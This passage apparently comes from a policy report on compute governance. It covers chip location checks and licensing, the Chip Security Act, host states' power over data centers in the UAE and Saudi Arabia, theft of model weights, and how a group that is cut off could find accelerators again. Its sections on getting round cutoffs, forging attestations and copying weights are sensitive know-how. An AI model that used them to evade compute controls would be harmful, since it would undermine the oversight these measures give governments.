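Like ZTE, a group that builds drones or robots is vulnerable to a cutoff because each new machine needs a new chip. A company that has promised its customers more compute every year is vulnerable too. But a government that runs a finished model in its own data center could keep running it on the chips it has, much as people who owned ZTE phones could still make calls in the spring of 2018.

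### Putting the control inside the chip

Several proposals would help enforce export controls after a chip is delivered. The simplest would let the chip prove where it is. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explains the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which proves its identity with the same kind of signed attestation that confidential computing uses.

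A server in Singapore sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 750 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer.

Knowing where chips are would help to catch the front companies that buy them in Malaysia, relabel them and send them to China. Grunewald says these shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. It would do very little about a ruler who openly keeps accelerators in the capital, where the exporter sent them. It also wouldn't show who is using a chip.

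Requiring each chip to hold a time-limited licence would have a much larger effect. James Petrie described one version, called offline licensing, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024). The chip works only while it holds a valid licence, a small file that a regulator has signed for that particular chip. When the licence runs out, the chip stops until its owner loads a new one. The file can arrive by any route, so the chip doesn't need a permanent connection. If licences lasted a month, a regulator that stopped issuing them would disable all 50,000 accelerators in the earlier example within a month, while ordinary wear at 5% a year would remove about 210.

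Petrie thought a firmware update could add this mechanism to existing chips that have certain security features, as Nvidia's H100 seemed to. But a group that expected a cutoff would refuse the update, so the mechanism would have to be in the chip before delivery. He acknowledged that someone with physical access could attack the hardware. He thought this might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips, though a state might consider it worth the effort.

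With remote disabling, a chip runs until it receives an order to stop. In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, and CNN reported that the machines were locked remotely after they reached Chechnya. The thieves were apparently still looking for a way around the lock, and could have sold the machines for parts. A group with a data center could block the order by disconnecting the data center from the internet. Offline licensing is harder to escape because disconnecting also cuts off the new licences the chips need to keep running.

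Nvidia opposes any such switch. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that hackers and hostile states would try to take over a built-in control, and that users could do nothing about the weakness. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s scheme to give the US government access to encrypted phone calls. A researcher soon found a serious flaw in it. Nvidia also had a commercial worry, because a few days before Reber's article, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely.

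His argument is strong against remote disabling and offline licensing. Someone who stole the signing key could issue licences to anyone, and if the licensing system broke down for longer than a licence lasted, hospitals and banks would lose the use of their chips along with the regulator's targets. His argument is much weaker against location checks, which give nobody control over the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also objects to location checks, because the added feature could give attackers a way in.

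The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, replies that chips already send out data on their temperature and power use, so adding location would need little change. Trade associations want the technology proven at global scale before the law requires it. The Fund calls this a "Catch-22", because nobody can prove it at that scale without deploying it. The Fund also argues that reliable location checks would let BIS approve more exports, since the bureau would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling.

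Nvidia has since adopted part of the idea. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which customers install themselves, reports where GPUs are and how they are working. According to Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the software can't disable a chip, and customers could at first decline to use it. On 30 November 2026, just before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before Congress, Nvidia said it would require the software from neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US. At the time, the software covered more than 100,000 GPUs, roughly 1% of the world's AI compute. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for refusing. Nvidia could presumably sell fewer chips to companies that refuse, but that again threatens only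 their future supply.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a location requirement since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act. The original bill would have made the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, shortly after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over chips smuggled to China. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version required neither location tracking nor remote shutdown. Chip makers could rely on their existing security practices, and the Commerce Department could waive some rules if they harmed American competitiveness.

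The act has since become part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill, alongside the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. By November the Senate's version included all three, and the Trump administration had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). By early December congressional leaders had cleared all three for the final text, which still awaited a vote. According to Eastland, Commerce would have to require either location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The reported terms would not require chip makers to build in an off-switch.

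The committee's version gave Commerce a year to finish its rules on reporting diverted chips. If the final act allows the same time, the rules could arrive as late as the end of 2027. At the current rate of growth, about 60% of the world's compute by then would come from chips sold during the wait.

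## What can a host state do to a data center on its soil?

A host state can stop almost any data center on its territory within a few days, and often within minutes. It commands the police and usually has authority over the grid and the telecoms carriers, so it doesn't need the operator's passwords. A foreign owner can sue afterwards but will probably wait years for a ruling. Taking over the machines and using them is much harder than stopping them.

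### From cut cables to nationalisation

The table lists the steps roughly from the quickest and mildest to the most drastic. The times are estimates, since few governments have tried any of these steps on an AI data center.

| Step | Time needed | What the host needs in law | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut network links | Minutes to hours | A condition in the carriers' licences, or an emergency order | Satellite links; other users of the same cables |
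| Cut power | Minutes to a few days | Grid rules, or an instruction to a state-owned utility | Batteries and generators; supply contracts |
| Withdraw permits | Weeks to months | Grounds under planning, environmental or business law, usually with notice and an appeal | Courts; an operator that keeps going anyway |
| Send in police | Hours | A warrant, or national security powers | Protests from the home state; encrypted disks |
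| Detain staff | Hours | A power of arrest and some accusation | Diplomatic pressure; other foreign workers leaving |
| Seize control | Days | Emergency, sanctions or wartime law | Missing passwords; retaliation; compensation claims |
| Nationalise | Weeks to months | A law or decree, normally with compensation | Arbitration; loss of future chips and allies |

A host state can easily cut a data center's network connection because a few licensed carriers own the cables. On 28 January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government ordered the main internet providers offline, and they went down within about half an hour. Kazakhstan shut down its internet during unrest in January 2022, when it hosted nearly a fifth of the world's bitcoin mining, and bitcoin's worldwide computing power fell by more than a tenth.

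AI text services need little bandwidth, though. A satellite terminal that uploads 20 megabits a second could in principle carry about 400,000 words a second, so an operator with a dish on the roof might keep serving some customers until the police removed the dish.

A power cut can take longer to shut a data center down. Large data centers have batteries that last for minutes, and many have diesel generators with fuel for a day or two. Generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so a site drawing 200 megawatts would need about 50,000 litres an hour. That is more than a typical tanker truck holds, and police could stop the trucks at the gate.

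Withdrawing a permit is slower, but it lets a government cite an ordinary reason for the closure, such as fire safety or water use. In a country with independent courts, the operator may get a judge to suspend the decision while it appeals, so a government that needs to act quickly would probably send the police instead.

A fortified building won't keep the host state's police out for long. In September 2019, several hundred German officers raided CyberBunker, a data center in a former military bunker whose operators rented servers to drug markets and other criminal sites. Police seized about 200 servers, though the investigation had taken years. A raid gives the host state the hardware, but the state can't read the disks if the tenant has encrypted them and keeps the keys abroad.

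A host can pressure a company's headquarters by detaining its staff. Brazilian police arrested a Facebook vice-president in March 2016 because WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, had not handed over messages in a drugs case. A judge ordered his release a day later. In September 2021, Google and Apple removed a Russian opposition voting app after officials threatened to prosecute their local employees. A host could use such a threat to make an operator switch machines off or keep them on. Companies can reduce the risk by giving administrator accounts only to people outside the country.

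Governments can also take control of a company without buying or confiscating it. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law on shortages of essential goods to gain a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in Nijmegen. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November.

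Nationalisation transfers ownership to the state. International law generally allows this if the state acts for a public purpose, doesn't discriminate, follows its own procedures and pays compensation. Many investment treaties let a foreign company take a state to arbitration if it breaks these rules. The United States has no such treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so an American company there would need a well-drafted contract or a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host state, as Britain does with the UAE. It would have to set up the subsidiary early, because tribunals reject claims from companies that restructure once they can see a dispute coming.

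Winning an arbitration award against the host state also wouldn't restart the data center. Former shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos, which the Russian state began to break up in 2003, won $50 billion in 2014 and were still trying to collect it more than a decade later. A Gulf government would probably worry less about an award than about losing its supply of American chips or having Washington freeze its money in the United States.

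### The Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE's main AI site shows how much a single host can control. In May 2025, the presidents of the UAE and the US unveiled a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. Its first phase, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, costs about $30 billion. The partners announced that G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, would build this phase and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia is to supply the accelerators and Cisco the networking. The Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner.

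Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls G42. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A landlord he controls would therefore be very unlikely to resist a government order on a tenant's behalf. Emirati officials might also be able to enter without a warrant or a permit dispute, by asking the landlord to let them in.

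State-backed companies also supply the electricity. Two of them are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra specifically for data centers, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). A dedicated plant would make it easier to cut off data centers without blacking out homes. The campus also couldn't easily find another supplier. At full load, the first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the data centers in the UAE do now, and all five gigawatts would use about a quarter as much as the whole country.

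Much less was in place by late 2026 than these plans suggest. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* reports that the first advanced Nvidia chips had arrived by May, but doesn't say how many. It puts the capacity expected to come online in 2026 at 500 megawatts, while Reuters puts it at 200. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* gives 250 and mentions unconfirmed estimates of 300 and 500. An executive of a state AI company said that work at the site "never stopped" during the war, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first 200 megawatts as almost finished in October. The National reported that month that progress on the first phase was unclear and that everything after it was still only planned.

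Demand was uncertain too. OpenAI, which officials expected to take 20% of the campus, had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

If a current accelerator needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, 200 megawatts would run around 100,000 of them. Only five or six American companies could fill an order of that size, so even the first stage would give the Emirati government power over a significant amount of compute. But 200 megawatts is only about a tenth of what OpenAI's whole fleet drew at the end of 2025.

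### Humain in Saudi Arabia

The Saudi state controls its main AI company, Humain, even more closely. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund, the sovereign wealth fund he chairs. The Saudi newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah* reported in September 2026 that Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, and says work is on schedule despite the war with Iran.

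Its approved chip supply has been much smaller than those plans. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to Humain and G42. The July 2026 rule that eased chip exports to the UAE didn't cover Saudi Arabia.

Humain, a Saudi state company, has also agreed to build a 500-megawatt data center for xAI, an American company that is now part of SpaceX. xAI would run the machines and Humain would provide the building, much as in Abu Dhabi. Where Humain buys the chips and runs them itself, the Saudi state controls the building, the hardware and the company that holds the passwords, so the main thing outsiders can do is withhold new supplies.

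### Who can stop the machines, and who can run them

When a foreign company operates a data center, either the company or the host state can stop the service, but both have to cooperate to keep it going. The host controls the site, often through a local landlord, and the operator controls the management software, the passwords and usually the keys to the model's weights. The host can cut the power, which makes the operator's passwords useless, and the operator can close the accounts, which leaves the host with working chips it can't control.

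The operator's control over the hardware weakens with time. Engineers with physical access can erase the disks, reset the servers' passwords and install new software. They could then load an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. With tens of thousands of accelerators, this would probably take a skilled team weeks or months, and the data center might run less efficiently than before. The host would also lose access to the operator's own model if the operator had kept the encryption keys safe.

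Control is undivided when the host state's own companies run the machines. Middle East AI News reported that the 2025 arrangement could let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going directly to G42. That single Emirati company could own the data centers that house up to 100,000 new chips a year and also operate them.

The UAE also wants more say over operators' remote access. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's head of cyber security, argued in November 2026 that data centers need protection as "sovereign assets" and that this should extend to every vendor with remote access to their systems (Khaleej Times, *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026). That is sensible against hackers, but American operators would use the same remote access to shut the machines down on Washington's orders.

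Suppose the Emirati government wants to stop a group that Washington protects, such as the leaders of an AI company helping an American president escape the limits on his office. Emirati officials could cut off the Abu Dhabi site in an hour. Washington could threaten to withhold chips or freeze Emirati investments. It also has troops near the site, at Al Dhafra Air Base, but using them to seize a data center from an ally would be extraordinary. The company would lose the accelerators in Abu Dhabi but could keep using the much larger number it rents in the United States.

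Washington's ability to stop a group that the Emirati government protects depends largely on who runs the group's machines. An American operator such as Oracle could shut them down remotely soon after receiving an order, and would risk prosecution if it refused. But the outcome could depend on which government acted first, because Emirati officials who expected the order could disconnect the site's management links. Software that was already running might then continue until something failed that only an administrator could fix, as it can on the AWS racks that customers keep in their own buildings. If the group used G42's own accelerators, Washington could do little more than cut off new chips and support, which would take years to shrink the fleet much.

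If the host government and the operator's home government both protect the group, the operator is the only party left at the site that could cut it off, and its executives would have to defy both governments to do so. A court in either country might still intervene, or a third country could impose sanctions or attack the site. Two governments could easily end up on the same side, since shared investments and military cooperation give each a reason to overlook what the other does with its AI.

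### When the host copies the model

A host state that wants power for itself may want to keep the data center running. If it copied an advanced model's weights and kept the chips, it could run the model itself, and neither the developer nor the cloud provider could cut it off. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, an early-2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that storing weights abroad makes theft more likely, especially if a data center's security is weak.

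The weights are most exposed when the model is running, because the accelerators can't use them in encrypted form. A host state could bribe or threaten an administrator, break in over the network, or tamper with the servers. Confidential computing makes tampering harder, but it offers limited protection against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, a team mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University connected a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. They could then forge the proofs that customers use to check that their model is running in a protected environment. A state that owned the building would have plenty of time to repeat such an attack.

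CSIS worried about the UAE because, according to a Wired investigation its paper cites, Emirati authorities and a state-controlled firm, DarkMatter, hacked and surveilled journalists and activists for years. After a scandal in 2019, G42 reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter. Most of the American debate, however, has been about whether China could get access to the chips through the UAE.

The safeguards reflect that concern. In 2024, Microsoft and G42 signed an assurance agreement on security, export controls and responsible AI, which they drew up in consultation with both governments. G42 told CSIS that it had removed Chinese equipment worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion from its data centers, and Microsoft officials said their staff had seen Huawei hardware thrown out. G42 is also piloting a system that the embassy calls the Common Operating Picture, which uses cryptography to track the work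 done on its clusters and lets American officials check for unauthorised users.

CSIS found several reasons for doubt. G42 said it had sold its stakes in Chinese technology firms, but Bloomberg reported that they had moved to Lunate, an investment company also overseen by Sheikh Tahnoun. The state-owned telecoms company e& still worked with Huawei. China hadn't complained publicly about the removal of its equipment, so the two governments might have had a quiet understanding.

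Emirati officials told CSIS that they accepted the need to separate from China in AI, even if it hurt their own companies. One strategist said the UAE had staked everything on working with the US. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, welcomed the tracking system as a voluntary step that could show whether anyone was misusing the clusters. The CSIS researchers toured a data center and found nothing to contradict the claim that its security matched normal American commercial standards, but they doubted that commercial security in either country would be enough against a determined state.

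The tracking system may well help catch a Chinese company renting chips under a false name, but it gives much less protection against the host state. G42 runs the system voluntarily and could presumably switch it off. The system is meant to detect users who break American or Emirati law, and the Emirati government writes its own laws. If the system did reveal that the government was misusing the chips, American officials would know sooner, but they would still need a way to stop it.

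### Data embassies

Some governments have tried to limit a host's powers by treaty. Estonia runs most of its public services online and fears a Russian attack, so in 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep backup copies of its most important records in a data center there. A server room without diplomats might not count as an embassy under the 1961 Vienna Convention, so the agreement spells out the protections. Estonia's space is exempt from search and seizure, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter it without permission.

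Saudi Arabia has proposed a broader version. In April 2025, its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three arrangements. A foreign government could have a data center for its own use, with immunities agreed by treaty. A company could run one under a foreign country's law. Under the third arrangement, a provider could host customers whose data fell under the law of a chosen foreign country. This would give a group little protection from a cutoff, because Saudi courts would help enforce that country's orders.

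Immunity mainly stops the host from entering the data center or accessing its data. It doesn't secure the electricity supply, and a host that broke its promises could cut the cables outside without touching the servers. A treaty partner can also withdraw, and the Saudi government could change its law by royal decree. The chips would still need licences from Washington, and a foreign cloud company running the servers would still be subject to its home state.

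After a coup, the host also has to decide which government owns the data embassy. The United States faced a similar choice with an ordinary embassy in 2019, when it recognised Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's president instead of Nicolás Maduro. In May that year, American police removed activists who were occupying the building with the Maduro government's permission and blocking Guaidó's representatives. If a group seized power in Tallinn, Luxembourg could likewise keep Estonia's records for the elected government and refuse the group access to them.

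### The strikes of 1 March 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks by striking Gulf states that hosted American forces. According to the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (cited in Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

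AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, groups of data centers with separate power and cooling, so that customers can survive the loss of one. In the UAE, two of the three zones went offline. Basic computing, storage and database services failed, along with much that depended on them. The ride-hailing and delivery app Careem, two payments firms and three large Emirati banks reported disruption. The strikes also cut power, and firefighting caused water damage. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other. AWS's fences and guards were there to keep out intruders.

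Data centers are vulnerable even if the servers aren't hit, because their cooling units and generators often stand outside. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that destroying some of the cooling could take a site fully offline (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Iranian media claimed that Iran had chosen Amazon's Bahrain site because of its support for the American military. AWS declined to comment.

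Two days after the strikes, AWS reported progress with repairs in the UAE. But a second Bahrain zone failed in April, taking the whole region offline. On 15 September, more than six months after the first attack, AWS said it could not restore the resources and data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE's zones, and that it was still working on the other two UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, many on advice AWS gave in March (The Times of Israel, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*).

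In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. The Emirati government is now redesigning the Abu Dhabi campus. Reuters reported that officials were likely to spread later phases over several sites around the country, with air defences and some facilities underground. The new sites would be harder for Iran to destroy, but all of them would still be under Emirati control.

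Iran has continued to threaten the companies and the countries that host them. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that he accused of aiding attacks on Iran. The banks and delivery firms that lost service in March had no part in the conflict, but they had rented machines in a country that was drawn into it. A group that rents compute abroad runs the same risk.

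## Can a group that has been cut off resume elsewhere?

A group that has lost its compute can probably resume small-scale AI work within days if it kept a copy of its model somewhere else. Replacing 100,000 accelerators would take months at best. Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf had moved elsewhere by September 2026, but banks and delivery apps mainly need ordinary processors, which are much easier to find than accelerators.

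### Copying the files

The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second moves them in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The table gives the times for larger amounts of data and a faster link.

| What the group moves | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of one large model | 2 TB | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
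| Documents and databases of a ministry (an invented figure) | 100 TB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Recordings on the scale of Unit 8200's | 8,000 TB | 74 days | 7.4 days |

Real transfers take somewhat longer, because other traffic shares the link and disks don't always keep up. The group also has to start copying before the cutoff. Unit 8200 had weeks of warning, but Railway had none.

A group that rented its model through the developer's service would have to switch to another model, perhaps an open-weight one it could download in half an hour. The new model might be weaker, and the instructions and tools the group had built for the old one might not work well with it.

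Software usually takes longer to move than files, as Railway's eight-hour recovery suggests. A group that moved from Nvidia chips to Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascends would also have to adapt the programs that run its model. Developers of popular open models often publish versions for several kinds of chip, but a group that had heavily modified its own model could need weeks to do this.

### Finding the accelerators

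Cloud companies rarely publish delivery times for large blocks of accelerators, so the best evidence comes from rental prices and the few deals that become public. Prices pointed to a severe shortage for most of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that by October, rents for Nvidia's H200 chip had risen 160% since January. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that customers renewing multi-year rentals of chips of that older generation had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026).

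Conditions changed quickly that month. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". An executive at a company that runs AI models for others said that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's best chips had fallen 30% to 40% in a few weeks. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese summary of The Information's report, says that 59% of participants at one event for trading compute contracts wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. It adds that long private contracts still dominate the market, so public prices cover only a small part of it.

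November's American rule on remote access was meant to cut off one set of tenants, but it made it easier for everyone else to find machines. Data centers in Southeast Asia expected to lose Chinese customers, so chips that would have gone there became available to others. The rule can't be the only cause, because rents for Nvidia's B300 chip had been falling since mid-October, according to figures in Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post that relays work by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

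The same post describes one of the few large blocks of chips publicly on offer, about 50,000 H200s at SpaceX. Anthropic was not going to renew its lease on them, and SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 per chip per hour. A customer who asked for them on 24 November, when SemiAnalysis published its report, would have waited at least five weeks. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, and by that measure the block equals roughly 20,000 current accelerators.

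Small and large rentals have become separate markets. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said rents were falling for blocks of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters. Musk sells this compute and has an interest in claiming strong demand, but the price cuts support his claim about small blocks.

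A provider might have to take machines from an existing customer to supply a new one. Anthropic and Google can leave their SpaceX contracts with 90 days' notice, according to TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can't compete'*, and Parekh writes that SpaceX can also end them. If he is right, SpaceX would need at least about three months to hand a very large cluster to someone else without breaking a contract. Few providers would give up a customer like Anthropic, which pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, for a group that another company had just cut off.

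The Chinese developer Moonshot comes closest to being an AI company that sought replacement compute after a government objected to its supply. The White House said that Moonshot had used Blackwell chips, which the US doesn't allow China to buy, through a data center in Thailand. Moonshot then held talks with providers in Europe about clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. It isn't clear whether Moonshot had lost the Thai machines, and the report doesn't mention a signed deal. A source told CNBC of a proposal that Moonshot pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would.

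The Chinese company Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in Southeast Asia, so at least one provider is willing to commit that many chips to one tenant. If data centers like the ones Oracle uses there don't get the licences they need by mid-February 2027, Tencent may become the first company that has to replace GPUs on that scale.

### Two websites that Amazon dropped

WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010. Attackers flooded its usual Swedish host with traffic, so WikiLeaks moved the site to Amazon's servers, which could absorb the attack. But the move made the site vulnerable to pressure on an American company. Staff of a Senate committee contacted Amazon on 30 November, and Amazon took the site down the next morning, according to Netcraft's *WikiLeaks ousted by Amazon moves to Europe*. Amazon denied acting under government pressure and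 said that WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service (Lefkow 2010, *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying*).

The Associated Press (2010) reported the same day that WikiLeaks was offline for hours and then returned through its Swedish host. It soon added a server at OVH in France. OVH had dropped the site by 5 December, after a French minister objected, and WikiLeaks again relied on Sweden. In *WikiLeaks and the PROTECT-IP Act*, Benkler (2011) lists each of these withdrawals and concludes that the technical side of the campaign against WikiLeaks "failed almost entirely". Thousands of volunteers had put up copies of the site, so removing it from one host made little difference.

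Cutting off the money worked much better. PayPal stopped processing donations on 4 December, and MasterCard and Visa followed within three days. Benkler estimates that WikiLeaks lost 80% to 90% of its revenue over the first two months. It could keep operating because a website costs little to run. A group that rented 10,000 Blackwell chips at $10 an hour each would owe $2.4 million a day, and few providers would keep serving it on credit.

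Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, took much longer to return. Amazon suspended it on 10 January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol, saying that Parler had repeatedly failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. Ten days later the site was only partly online and had no settled host, according to Snopes' *Is Parler Being Supported by a Russian Company?* (2021). Parler reopened on 15 February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Parler back online after getting boot from Amazon over riot* (2021), but its earlier posts seemed to be gone.

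WikiLeaks already had a willing host, but Parler needed five weeks to find one, even though there was no shortage of machines. The New York Times (2021) reported that many large hosting companies refused Parler, and that it returned with the help of SkySilk, a small provider near Los Angeles, and two other small firms.

Both cases are weak evidence about whether a group could replace a large AI system, because text and social media posts need storage and ordinary servers, which thousands of companies sell. A volunteer can host a copy of the diplomatic cables on a home computer but can't lend anyone a cluster of accelerators. Parler's experience is still relevant to small AI users, because it shows how long refusals alone can delay a customer with a bad reputation.

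### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

Bitcoin mining is a better comparison because it uses a lot of specialised hardware. Miners earn bitcoin by running machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. Researchers can use data from the network itself to estimate the world's guessing rate in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates how much of that computing power is in each country, using data from some of the groups that miners join to share their earnings.

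China had about three quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining in September 2019, but its share was already falling when the government cracked down in mid-2021. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that computing power worldwide fell by 38% in June, roughly China's share at the time. It reached its lowest point, 57 exahashes per second, on 27 June. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) reports that within about six months, by 21 December, it had recovered to 194, almost its level before the crackdown, and that it set a record of 248 in February 2022.

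Many of the machines moved abroad. The US share of mining rose from 17% in April 2021 to 35% in August, and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%. Miners who moved to Kazakhstan soon faced power cuts and then the internet shutdown of January 2022.

But the recovery overstates how much equipment moved. It includes new machines, and some of the old ones never left. In the Cambridge data, China's hashrate dropped to zero in July and August, then jumped to 30 exahashes in September. The Cambridge researchers doubted that anyone could have built so much in a month, and thought many miners had stayed in China and hidden their location. By January 2022, China had about 40 of the world's 188 exahashes, second to the US.

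An AI cluster is harder to move than a mining operation. The miners owned their machines, while a tenant whose account is closed has no hardware to take away. A typical mining machine weighs about 15 kilograms, draws about 3 kilowatts and can run in a shed with fans. Each of Nvidia's large racks links 72 accelerators, weighs more than a tonne, and needs liquid cooling and well over 100 kilowatts. Cheap power was often enough to attract miners, but few existing buildings can power and cool thousands of accelerators.

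Each mining machine guesses alone and needs only a modest internet connection, though delays cost it some revenue. Training a large model, by contrast, requires thousands of accelerators to exchange results many times a second, so they need very fast links and normally sit on one site.

Inference falls between the two. An eight-chip server with Nvidia's B300s has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model. Two linked servers would have ample memory to run it. Each pair can answer requests without the others, so a group that only runs a finished model could rent many small clusters in different buildings. Prices for clusters of that size are falling.

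Miners also had somewhere to go when China banned mining, because several American states had cheap electricity, spare hosting space and friendly laws. A group under American sanctions would find far fewer places willing to host it.

### What a group could expect, by size

The table assumes that the group uses current accelerators, worth about 2.5 H100s each, for inference and has its weights and encryption keys outside the closed account. It also assumes that the group can pay $10 to $12 per accelerator per hour, SpaceX's recent price for small clusters, and that the market has not changed since late November 2026. The power column allows 2 kilowatts per accelerator. The waiting times are rough judgements based on the cases above, since no group has publicly tried resuming elsewhere at the larger sizes.

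| Accelerators | Rent per day | Power | Wait if no government objects | Wait if the US has sanctioned the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $24,000–29,000 | 0.2 megawatts | Hours to days | Days to weeks |
| 10,000 | $2.4–2.9 million | 20 megawatts | Two weeks to three months | Several months, and possibly never at full size |
| 100,000 | $24–29 million | 200 megawatts | Three months to over a year | Probably never, unless China supplies them |

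A group that needs 100 accelerators could rent them from many small companies. The accelerators would fill 12 servers and could run six copies of a trillion-parameter model, each handling many requests at once. That might be enough to write propaganda or plan operations, but not to run a ministry. If the group is notorious, resuming elsewhere would more realistically take five weeks, as it did for Parler, than a few days. A provider could seriously harm a group this small only by cutting it off at a critical moment, such as the first night of a coup.

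Whether a group could replace 10,000 accelerators depends heavily on timing. In late 2026 it could have put together several blocks of a few thousand chips within weeks, or waited for SpaceX's H200s. In the summer it would have faced rising prices and competition from tenants willing to pay double to stay where they were. A single connected cluster for training would take longer to find than separate blocks for inference. The group would also need a bank still willing to move millions of dollars a day.

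If a group needed 100,000 accelerators, the few companies large enough to help would have little to spare, and building a new site would be no quicker. The fastest known example is xAI's Colossus, built in an empty factory in Memphis in 2024. xAI says it took 122 days to set up with 100,000 accelerators. But xAI had money, government tolerance and chips on order from Nvidia, and a group that had just been cut off might have none of these.

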